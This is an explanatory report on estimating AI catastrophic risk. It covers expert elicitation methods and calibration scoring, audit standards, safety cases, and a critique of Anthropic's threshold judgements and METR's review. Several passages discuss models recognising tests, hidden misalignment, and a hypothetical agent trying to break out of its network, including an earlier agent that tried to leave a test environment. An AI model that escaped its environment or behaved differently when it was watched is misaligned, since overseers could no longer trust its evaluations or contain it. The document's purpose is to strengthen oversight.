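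The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan showed the danger of assuming that failures are independent. A tsunami knocked out backup power at several reactors at once, and three cores melted. Suppose a plant has two backup generators, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood disables both, the chance of losing both is about 11 in 10,000, or eleven times as high. Better data on the individual generators wouldn't reveal that the independence assumption was wrong.

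Even the nuclear record is too short to confirm the original estimate. About 100 American reactors running for 40 years give 4,000 reactor-years. If the true chance of a core melt were 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one in that time would be about 18 per cent. A single accident is therefore weak evidence that the figure was too low. Engineers have much more data on parts such as pumps and valves, because plants contain many of them and their failures are common enough to count.

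AI modellers have no comparably long record of how often AI helps an attacker complete a given step, and the systems change before one can build up. An attacker may also switch methods when a developer strengthens a safeguard, whereas a pump doesn't adapt when an engineer improves a valve. The nuclear experience supports using risk models to find weak points in AI safety, but it gives little reason to trust their estimates of very small probabilities.

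Safety rules in all five industries that Touzet and colleagues compared, including nuclear power and aviation, combine estimates of probability with fixed requirements, for example that a system must withstand specified failures. Engineers can often show that a design meets such a requirement because they know what each part does. AI developers mostly can't do this for systems whose behaviour comes from training, so an AI standard that borrowed only the probability estimates would rely on them more than nuclear regulators do.

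## Structured expert judgement

Most of the uncertain numbers in an AI risk model come from experts, whose answers depend partly on how they are asked. *Expert elicitation* is a fixed procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts. Engineers, volcanologists and public health agencies have used it for decades where data are missing.

People who know a subject well can still judge their own uncertainty poorly. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared the answers of 530 experts with the true values. The experts had answered questions from their own fields, 580 in all. About three-quarters of them gave ranges that fitted the true values so badly that a standard statistical test would reject them.

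### From an opinion to an estimate

If a developer asked a security specialist how much its new model would help criminals, the answer would depend on which specialist it chose, how the specialist interpreted "help", and perhaps what they had read recently. A formal elicitation tries to control these influences.

The organiser selects experts by stated criteria and asks them about jobs, shares and funding that could affect their answers. They then write a question that an observation could settle, at least in principle. For example, they could ask "Out of 100 ransomware attempts on firms with fewer than 50 staff, how many would succeed if the attackers had this model?" rather than "Will AI make ransomware worse?", which is too vague. The first question has a definite answer, even if nobody will ever run the experiment. Cooke and colleagues recommend describing a thought experiment of this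 kind. Experts can still misunderstand the question, as two did in SaferAI's pilot study on hacking puzzles.

Each expert first answers alone and in writing, usually with a range as well as a best guess. If the panel started with a discussion, the most senior or confident speaker could set a number that everyone else only adjusted slightly. The experts then compare and discuss their estimates and reasons, and revise their answers privately. Finally, the organiser combines the answers using a rule chosen in advance.

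The rule used to combine experts' estimates can greatly change the result. Suppose one expert is 90 per cent sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90 per cent sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions instead puts about half the probability in each expert's range, which preserves their disagreement.

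In an example from Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of American ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave 533, while averaging their distributions and taking the median gave a number close to 200. Over 570 predictions, the error from the first method was typically 1.46 times the error from the second. An organiser should therefore ask experts for ranges even if the regulator wants only a single number.

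### Delphi, IDEA, SSHAC and the classical model

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the *Delphi* method in the 1950s. Without meeting, experts send their estimates to an organiser, receive an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and revise their estimates over two or more rounds. Anonymity reduces the influence of rank and personality, but experts may still move their estimates towards the middle simply because others are there. A 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Many of these studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence about specialists estimating rare disasters.

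The *IDEA* protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) modifies Delphi by letting the experts talk between two private estimates. They use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but they don't have to agree. The organiser then averages their final answers. SaferAI's risk models use this protocol. Murray and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found it improved accuracy, but their pilot allowed only five minutes of discussion per question, which is probably too little to resolve a real disagreement about how criminals work.

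The *SSHAC* process takes its name from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which published it in 1997. In the 1980s, two large American studies had produced very different estimates of the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear plants in the eastern United States. The committee concluded that the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than technical.

SSHAC gives experts separate roles. Resource experts present data, proponents argue for particular theories, and evaluators assign probabilities to the competing theories. An evaluator has to consider every technically defensible theory, including ones they reject. A panel of peer reviewers follows the study from the start, so it can object before the results are final. Studies have four levels, and the most demanding can take years and cost millions of dollars.

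In the *classical model*, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts also answer test questions whose true answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. Experts who do better on these get more weight on the study's main questions.

| Protocol | Contact between experts | Usual combining rule | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written rounds | Median of the last round | Nobody knows whose estimate is whose |
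| IDEA | Discussion between two private estimates | Equal-weight average | Experts commit to a number before hearing others |
| SSHAC | Workshops with separate roles | Evaluators weigh competing theories | Peer reviewers follow the whole study |
| Classical model | Interviews or a supervised group session | Average weighted by test scores | Known answers show who is calibrated |

An organiser can also combine them, for example by adding test questions to an IDEA workshop.

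### How the classical model scores an expert

For each test question, the expert gives three values. They think the true answer has a 5 per cent chance of being below the lowest value, a 50 per cent chance of being below the middle one and a 95 per cent chance of being below the highest. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers should fall in the four bins.

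Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the mismatch with this formula:

T = 2n × Σ s ln(s/p)

In this formula, n is the number of test questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in a bin, p is the share that should have fallen there, and Σ sums over the four bins. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. With many independent questions, T follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, because any three of the shares determine the fourth.

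Suppose there are 10 test questions, and the true answers fall in an expert's four bins 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. Then:

T = 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2) ≈ 0.89

The calibration score is about 0.83, which is the highest possible with 10 questions because a perfect match would need half an answer in each outer bin.

A second expert gives much narrower ranges, and the true answers fall in the bins 3, 2, 2 and 3 times. Six of the ten answers lie outside ranges that should have contained nine of them:

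T = 20 × (0.3 ln 6 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.3 ln 6) ≈ 15.0

The score is now about 0.002. An expert this confident would rarely do so badly by luck, so the ranges were probably too narrow.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The model also gives an information score, which is higher when the expert's probability is concentrated in a small part of the plausible range. For one question, the score is Σ p ln(p/r), where p is the probability the expert assigns to each bin and r is the bin's share of the plausible range. If the plausible range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores about 0.23, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15. The overall information score is the average over the questions.

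The weight is the product of the two scores, with a cutoff:

weight = calibration score × information score, or zero if the calibration score is below the cutoff

If the well-calibrated expert gave the wide ranges and the overconfident expert gave the narrow ones, the well-calibrated expert's weight before any cutoff is 0.83 × 0.23, or 0.19, and the overconfident expert's is 0.002 × 1.15, or 0.002. The well-calibrated expert gets about 99 per cent of the total weight, although the overconfident expert was five times as informative. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined estimate the best score on the test questions.

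The cutoff can remove most of a panel. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) lists the results of 33 studies, and in 12 of them the weighted estimate was identical to one expert's. Cooke says that experts with no weight haven't been rejected, because a smaller group already captures what they contributed. A regulator who consulted ten experts may still find it hard to defend a safety decision based on only one expert's estimate.

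### Whether performance weights work

An early comparison found that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 44 of 45 studies. But as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, the comparison scored the estimates on the same questions used to set the weights. The comparison also used the same formula, calibration times information, to set the weights and to judge the result.

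Colson and Cooke used *cross-validation* to deal with the reuse of questions. For a study with ten test questions, for example, they set the weights using eight and scored the result on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance of a result at least that lopsided. Cooke and colleagues later extended the check to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

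Results varied widely between studies. Performance weights scored less than half as well as equal weights on the held-back questions in a study of surgical procedures, but more than seven times as well in a study of flight crew errors. Performance weights generally worked best when the panel included at least one well-calibrated expert.

Performance weights have the advantage because they give narrower ranges, not because they are better calibrated. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on the questions held back was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this loss modest and more than outweighed by the extra information in the narrower ranges. That is reasonable for many engineering decisions. But for a regulator checking whether a catastrophic risk might exceed a limit, a range that is too narrow is worse than one that is too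 wide, so equal weights may be the better choice.

Other researchers found that performance weights had a smaller advantage or none. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, questioned whether the weights would work on new questions. He removed one test question at a time, set the weights with the rest and predicted the missing answer. According to Colson and Cooke, performance weights did better in 9 of his 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Another team that used this method found a significant advantage in 28 studies but no significant difference in 40.

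Cooke argues that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80 per cent chance of landing heads and another says 20 per cent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and their average is 50 per cent. If the tester removes one tail, the remaining tosses contain an extra head, so the first expert gets four times as much weight as the second. The weighted average then gives the missing tail only a 32 per cent chance. Removing a head likewise gives the missing head a 32 per cent chance, so performance weights do worse than equal weights whichever toss the tester removes. The criticism is sound, and removing two questions at a time instead of one probably reduces the bias without eliminating it.

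The number of test questions is a more basic problem. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's 2015 argument that 10 questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke replied that they had ignored a large public record of expert performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experimental evidence will settle the matter. Noisy test scores can make performance weights worse than equal weights even when some experts are better, because the weights partly reflect luck.

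Cooke and colleagues tested whether luck alone explained the differences between experts by randomly shuffling each panel's answers among its members, question by question, 1,000 times. If it did, the real panel's average calibration score should rank in the top 5 per cent of the shuffled panels' scores in about two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others, at least within one set of questions. The researchers estimate that luck alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

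Cooke invented the model and co-wrote much of the work that supports it, so independent experiments would be valuable. The evidence is good enough to justify testing experts, but weaker on how much the results should change their weights. For single-number predictions, most of the gain comes from averaging experts' full distributions instead of their middle estimates. This cuts the typical error by about 32 per cent, and performance weights cut the remaining error by only 12 per cent. An organiser who cannot find good test questions can therefore still get most of the benefit by averaging full distributions.

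### Test questions for catastrophes that haven't happened

Nobody can test an expert on past AI-assisted pandemics, so the test questions have to cover a subject similar enough to be relevant and have answers that the experts don't already know.

Finished but unpublished experiments are a good source of questions for experts. Before the results of the 2026 laboratory trial came out, an organiser could have asked biologists what share of the novices with AI would complete all three core tasks. That question tests beliefs about how much AI helps real people, which is a step in the risk model. For cyber risk, the organiser could ask how many ransomware attacks the police will record next quarter.

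AI benchmark scores are easier to collect, but many questions about them may provide little more information than one. If AI improves faster than everyone expects, experts will guess too low on all of them. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that the usual calibration score counts these misses as separate failures. In the extreme case, the answers to all ten questions fall in the same bin. A perfectly calibrated expert would then score about 0.001 if it was a middle bin and almost zero if it was an outer one.

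This can matter in less extreme cases too. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have failed 5 per cent of well-calibrated experts failed up to 68 per cent. In three real studies, on political violence, terrorism and conflict, and oil markets and growth, 18 to 21 test questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although conclusions about individual experts depended on how he modelled the links between questions. Extra questions of the same kind soon stop helping. By his calculation, if the correlation between every pair of questions is at least 0.25, they can't carry more information than about 15 independent questions, however many are asked. For an AI panel, a few questions on each of laboratory work, criminal groups, safeguards and model capabilities would be more informative than 50 about benchmarks.

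### How well experts have forecast AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a forecasting tournament with 80 experts on catastrophic risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier contests. Participants forecast near-term events and the chance of human extinction. In 2025 the institute checked what probability each group had assigned to the AI progress that had since happened.

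| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The four results share a cause, so they are closer to one large miss than four separate ones. They still suggest that a good forecasting record in politics and economics may not carry over to AI.

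It is even less clear that people who predict benchmarks well also predict catastrophes well. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap, and the institute later found no clear link between participants' near-term accuracy and their views of extinction risk. Weighting everyone by benchmark accuracy would give the experts more influence and raise the combined estimate. But someone who is right about the speed of AI progress can still be wrong about how many people would use AI for an attack or how well governments would respond.

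Conditional questions reduce this problem by separating what AI will be able to do from what would follow. In another 2025 study, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The median expert didn't expect that before 2030, but tests suggested that a model had already done it by April 2025. The experts were wrong about the date, but a regulator could still move straight to their 1.5 per cent estimate, although nobody knows whether that estimate was good.

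Experts disagree widely about when AI will match people, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Other respondents, chosen at random, answered a question about every occupation instead of every task, and their combined forecast put the 50 per cent date at 2116. The two events are nearly the same, but the dates were 69 years apart. A similar survey only a year earlier had put the date for tasks at 2060.

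The spread of expert opinion is useful evidence in itself. If half a panel puts a risk at 1 in 10,000 and the other half at 1 in 100, at least half the panel is badly wrong, and a regulator should know that before seeing an average. Close agreement is less informative, because experts who have read the same reports can agree and all be wrong.

### Overconfidence

Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow. Under the IDEA protocol, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and then say how confident they are that the truth lies in the range. Epidemiologists and ecologists used this format in three studies that Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues published in 2010. After the researchers adjusted the ranges to 80 per cent confidence, the ranges contained the truth 68 per cent of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than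 in most earlier work.

Averaging the experts' distributions improves calibration more. In the 49 studies, equally weighted panels had an average calibration score of 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected of a perfectly calibrated source, although most of the individual experts failed the calibration test. When experts disagree, the averaged distribution becomes wider, which compensates for their narrow ranges. Averaging the ends of the ranges instead loses this benefit. Colson and Cooke report that estimates made that way failed the calibration test in 18 of 33 studies.

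These results come from ordinary quantities, such as infection rates or the flow of gas through pipes. Nobody has enough outcomes to check whether averaging also fixes overconfidence about events that have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening.

### Anchoring

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25 per cent after a 10 and 45 per cent after a 65.

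Having experts make their first estimates privately keeps them from anchoring on one another, and asking for the lowest and highest values first delays their best guess. Neither technique helps when the question itself contains the anchor. In SaferAI's pilot, the experts saw the 25 per cent baseline before they estimated the criminals' chance of success with AI. They needed a baseline to judge how much AI added, but nobody can tell how much that number, rather than the evidence, influenced their answers.

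In experiments, warning people about anchoring has usually done little to reduce it. An organiser could instead measure anchoring by giving half the experts a baseline of 15 per cent and the other half 35 per cent. If AI's estimated effect changes a lot with the baseline, the estimate is unreliable, and the regulator should see both estimates.

### Shared sources

Averaging works best when experts make different mistakes. If every pair of experts has errors with the same correlation, c, then n experts are worth this many independent ones:

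n/(1 + (n − 1)c)

With ten experts and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent experts. A hundred such experts would be equivalent to just under two. The correlation could well be high in AI safety, since the field is small and many people in it read the same few evaluations.

The usual remedy is to recruit people from different disciplines and employers and ask each for their sources. SaferAI also put colleagues from the same organisation in separate discussion groups. SSHAC goes further by inviting proponents of rival theories, so that the evaluators hear arguments they might not have looked for. There is little direct evidence on how much these steps lower the correlation. Discussion can raise it, since one persuasive but mistaken expert can mislead the whole panel.

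Performance weights don't solve the problem either. If all the experts relied on the same flawed report, they may all score the same on the test questions and so receive the same weight.

### Financial interest

Many of the people who know most about an advanced AI model work for its developer and own shares in the company. Outsiders can have interests too, for example if they sell safety testing or depend on donors who are worried about catastrophe. Excluding everyone with an interest could leave a panel that knows little about the technology.

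Disclosure is the easiest remedy for conflicts of interest, but it can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. Advisers exaggerated more when the other person knew about the payment than when it was secret, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the exaggeration.

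Test questions don't reliably expose a financial interest. Clemen asked whether the classical model gives experts a reason to report honestly on every question. Cooke designed the score so that, in the long run, experts do best by stating their true beliefs. But this incentive works only on questions that someone will check. An employee could answer the test questions honestly, earn a high weight, and then understate the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody will ever be able to check.

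SSHAC's division of roles looks more promising for AI. A developer's engineers could present data and answer questions as resource experts, while people without a stake in the company set the probabilities. This uses the engineers' knowledge without giving them control of the result, although they could still choose which data to present. Nobody has yet shown that this division of roles produces more accurate estimates of AI risk.

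An organiser can also report separately the answers of people with and without a stake in the result. Suppose a developer's employees put a yearly risk at 0.1 per cent on average, and an equal number of outsiders put it at 1 per cent. The combined average is 0.55 per cent, just over a limit of 0.5 per cent. A few more employees on the panel would have brought it under the limit, and a regulator who saw only the combined figure could not know that.

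## Documenting and auditing a judgement

A regulator can notice an unbalanced panel only if someone recorded who sat on it and what each member answered. A *documented judgement* is a conclusion reached without a decisive test and written down with its evidence, reasoning, uncertainty and author, so that others can check it. NIST's playbook suggests that organisations note which risks they don't measure and why, but an outsider would need more information than that to check a judgement.

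### What a checkable record contains

Suppose a company lets an AI agent write software on its own network and worries that the agent might break into another organisation's systems. The company has set a limit of 3 per cent on the chance of this happening in the next six months. Its record might look like this, with invented figures.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chance of a break-in over six months is about 1 per cent, which is below the limit |
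| Evidence for | The agent made no attempt to leave the network in 40,000 monitored sessions |
| Evidence against | The company's previous agent twice tried to leave a test environment |
| Why no test decides it | The agent may recognise a test, and 40,000 clean sessions are compatible with up to 22 attempts in the 300,000 sessions planned |
| Assumptions | The agent will make ten attempts, and the network's barriers will stop all but 1 in 1,000 |
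| Range | 0.2 to 2 per cent, for 2 to 20 attempts |
| Dissent | One of six reviewers thinks 1 attempt in 100 would get through, which gives about 10 per cent |
| Who decided | The head of research, whose bonus depends on launching the agent |
| What would change the conclusion | Any real attempt that gets out, or any success in 3,000 staged attempts |
| Review date | In three months, or sooner if the company changes the agent |

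An outside reader can redo the main calculation, since ten attempts with a 1 in 1,000 chance each give about 1 per cent. They can also see that the range is weak because it varies the number of attempts but not the barriers, which are what the dissenting reviewer disputes. If the company had published only "1 per cent, range 0.2 to 2", the risk would have looked safely below the limit, and nobody outside would have known which number to question.

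Stating in advance what evidence would change the conclusion makes it harder to explain away bad results later. By the rule of three, 3,000 staged attempts without a success would support the 1 in 1,000 figure, if the testers try what the agent would try.

The company should finish the record before it decides and keep the old versions when it makes changes. Developers already do some of this in system cards, the reports on testing and safety that they publish with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 begins with a dated list of corrections. One correction changes Anthropic's account of which public puzzles it used in training, which affects how readers should interpret the model's score on similar puzzles.

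### How auditors examine an estimate

Financial auditors routinely check figures that no test can verify. In many countries they follow International Standard on Auditing 540 (ISA 540), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board revised in 2018. For companies listed in the United States they follow the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's AS 2501, revised the same year. Both standards give three main approaches, which the auditor can combine.

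One way to audit an estimate is to test the process management used to produce it. The auditor checks whether the method suits the purpose, whether the data are accurate and whether the assumptions are consistent with the company's other plans. If a company values a business by assuming 4 per cent growth but budgets for 2 per cent, the auditor asks why. This approach works well for AI because it can find bad reasoning even when nobody knows the true risk. For example, an auditor could compare the number of users in a developer's risk estimate with the number the developer gives its investors.

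The auditor can also build an independent estimate, either a single figure or a range. Under ISA 540, the range may include only amounts that the evidence supports and the auditor considers reasonable. For a catastrophic AI risk, the range will often be too wide to show whether the risk is within the limit. If the range runs from 0.1 to 10 per cent and the limit is 1 per cent, the auditor cannot reject a developer's estimate of 0.5 per cent or a critic's estimate of 5 per cent. An independent estimate is more useful for parts of the risk, such as how often skilled testers get past a safeguard.

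The remaining approach is to look at later events. If a company estimates in December that a lawsuit will cost $10 million and settles it in February for $14 million, the auditor learns the actual cost before signing the accounts. AI developers make their main decision before release, so most later events come too late to affect it. A developer could release a model to a few hundred customers first and watch what happens, but a few months without an incident would be little evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

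ISA 540 also requires auditors to compare a company's earlier estimates with their outcomes to learn how well the company estimates. A wrong estimate doesn't prove that the company was careless, since it may not have had the information it needed at the time. For AI, this comparison is possible only for predictions whose outcomes are now known, such as how many dangerous requests a filter would miss.

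Auditors also look for bias in one direction. Each of a company's estimates may be defensible, but if all of them are at the favourable end of their ranges, management is probably skewing the result. Suppose a developer made ten predictions about what its models would be able to do, and nine proved too low. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of nine or more being too low would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1 per cent. The errors may share an innocent cause, such as AI progress that surprised everyone, but a regulator should still expect the next estimate to be too low.

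Auditors don't always use these methods well. Emily Griffith, Jacqueline Hammersley and Kathryn Kadous interviewed experienced auditors for a 2015 study of complex estimates. They found that auditors tended to verify the pieces of management's model one by one instead of asking whether the whole estimate made sense. Someone auditing AI risk who starts from the developer's risk model could easily do the same, and would then be unlikely to notice a scenario the model leaves out.

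### What supervisors found in banks' adjustments

Banks often have to correct a model by judgement, and their supervisors have examined how they do it. IFRS 9, an international accounting standard in force since 2018, requires banks to set money aside for the loan losses they expect. For a group of loans, a simple version of the calculation is:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost in a default × amount owed

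If customers owe a bank $10 million, 2 per cent of the loans are likely to default, and the bank loses 40 per cent of the amount owed on each defaulted loan, the expected loss is $80,000.

When a bank's managers think its model of loan losses has missed something, they add a *post-model adjustment*, or overlay. Banks made large ones in 2020. Their models predicted defaults from unemployment and economic output, but during the pandemic governments were paying wages and letting borrowers postpone repayments, which had no close precedent in the data. Many banks released part of the money they had set aside in 2021, when the defaults they had feared didn't happen.

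The European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed banks' 2020 accounts and called for clearer explanations of these adjustments. In 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB) published a review of how large banks allow for new risks, such as energy shocks and climate change. The ECB preferred adjustments tied to a named risk and the borrowers exposed to it, and criticised broad "umbrella" adjustments with no clear link to either.

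Suppose a manager in the example expects high energy prices to double defaults among factories, which owe $2 million of the $10 million. The extra loss is $2 million × 0.02 × 0.40, or $16,000. A manager who adds 20 per cent to the whole $80,000 for "uncertainty" also gets $16,000, but only the first manager has made a prediction that someone can check, by seeing whether factories default more than other borrowers.

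An AI developer that suspects a model under-performs in tests could likewise raise its estimate of what the model can do, and document the reason for the increase, its size, and what evidence would justify removing it. The banking reviews support documenting adjustments like this, but they mostly examined methods and explanations, so they don't show that well-explained adjustments made loss estimates more accurate.

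### Laying out the argument in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms write them after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The writer starts with a main claim, splits it into smaller claims, and continues until evidence can support each one directly. At every split, the writer has to explain why the smaller claims together are enough to support the larger one.

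Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) similarly divides its argument about misalignment (models acting on aims their developers didn't intend) into eight main claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so a critic who thinks of a missing scenario knows which claim it would undermine.

The third claim is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support it: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic considers two of these lines enough to conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two enough to conclude that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four lines can justify "very unlikely" only if they are at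 least partly independent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a 20 per cent probability of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and that each line of support divides the odds by three. Four independent lines cut the odds to 1 to 324, a probability of about 0.3 per cent. If the lines overlap so much that they count as only one, the odds fall only to 1 to 12, or about 8 per cent. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would weaken more than one line, because the behaviour tests and the experience with earlier models both depend partly on how models act when people examine them.

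Assessors decide how confident to be in a safety case partly by looking for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim could be false even though the evidence for it is accurate. One defeater for the claim that a model's good behaviour in tests shows good intentions is that the model may recognise when it is being tested. Assessors list the defeaters, check which ones the evidence rules out and report the rest.

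Another approach is to give each claim a probability and combine the probabilities. If a case depends on eight claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is about 66 per cent if they are independent. If they are not, it could be anywhere from 60 to 95 per cent. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed such techniques in 2017, found little evidence that they gave trustworthy results, and showed that they could produce implausible ones. Listing the remaining defeaters seems more useful than giving a confidence score, because a regulator can ask the developer to deal with each one.

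Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. The review may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it adds little independent scrutiny because Claude is Anthropic's own AI model.

### Anthropic's threshold decisions

Anthropic's records show how such judgements work in practice. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defines capability thresholds that call for stronger protection. One threshold concerns AI research and development (R&D), because a model that could replace AI researchers might speed up progress beyond people's ability to supervise it. Others concern chemical and biological weapons.

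| Model | Date | Main evidence cited on AI R&D | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Test results and a survey of 18 staff | Below the threshold |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | A survey of 16 staff | Below the threshold |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Comparison with Mythos Preview | No advance on the most capable model |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Comparison with human engineers and with the trend | Well below human engineers |
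| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Comparison with Fable 5 | Not more capable overall |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Comparison with Mythos 5.1 and measures of research pace | Far from replacing research staff |

Anthropic warned with Opus 4.5 that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that most of the autonomy tests had stopped being informative. In one test, which asked the model to make software run faster, it reached a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental setup. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work, so the test could no longer show that the model fell short of the threshold.

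Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey, in which it asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines this evidence in detail. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Anthropic was using the survey to support a claim that the risk was very low, but all 16 employees would have chosen "unlikely" even if each thought the chance was 40 per cent.

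Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. Following up only the alarming answers also biases the result, because people who misread a question at random will sometimes overstate the model's ability and sometimes understate it, and only the overstatements get corrected.

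Anthropic told staff in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to decide on a higher safety level, and in one table it asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead staff to give lower answers. It also doubted that staff could judge AI's effect on their own work, partly because experienced programmers in its own 2025 trial believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

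METR also objected to Anthropic's argument because a model could greatly speed up AI research without replacing researchers, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other sciences. METR thought this was likely correct but needed an explicit argument.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low when it published its review in May, three months after Anthropic released the model. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a field of research. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. The judgement was therefore probably right but poorly supported, and much of the support came only after the release.

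The review was not fully independent because Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR published two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections Anthropic was expected to make, and it recommends the original. With both versions, readers can see that METR found the misleading sentence about the survey, which they might not have learned from the corrected version alone.

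Several later judgements depend on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance beyond the company's most capable one, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Fable 5. This is reasonable when the older model's assessment was sound and the new model is no stronger. But small gains add up, and if each of five models were 10 per cent more capable than the one before, the last would be 61 per cent more capable than the model that started the chain. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepted the comparisons but complained that the autonomy tests were saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes".

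The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives two main reasons for the AI R&D judgement. The model's abilities are at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1, and internal measures don't show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. The summary mentions no staff survey. Pace is a more direct measure of the harm than an opinion about whether the model could replace a junior researcher, but someone still has to estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI. Anthropic had also changed its AI R&D threshold by August, so the judgements in the table weren't all made against the same threshold.

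Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2). It made the CB-2 judgement because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. The summary gives no probability that the CB-2 judgement is wrong.

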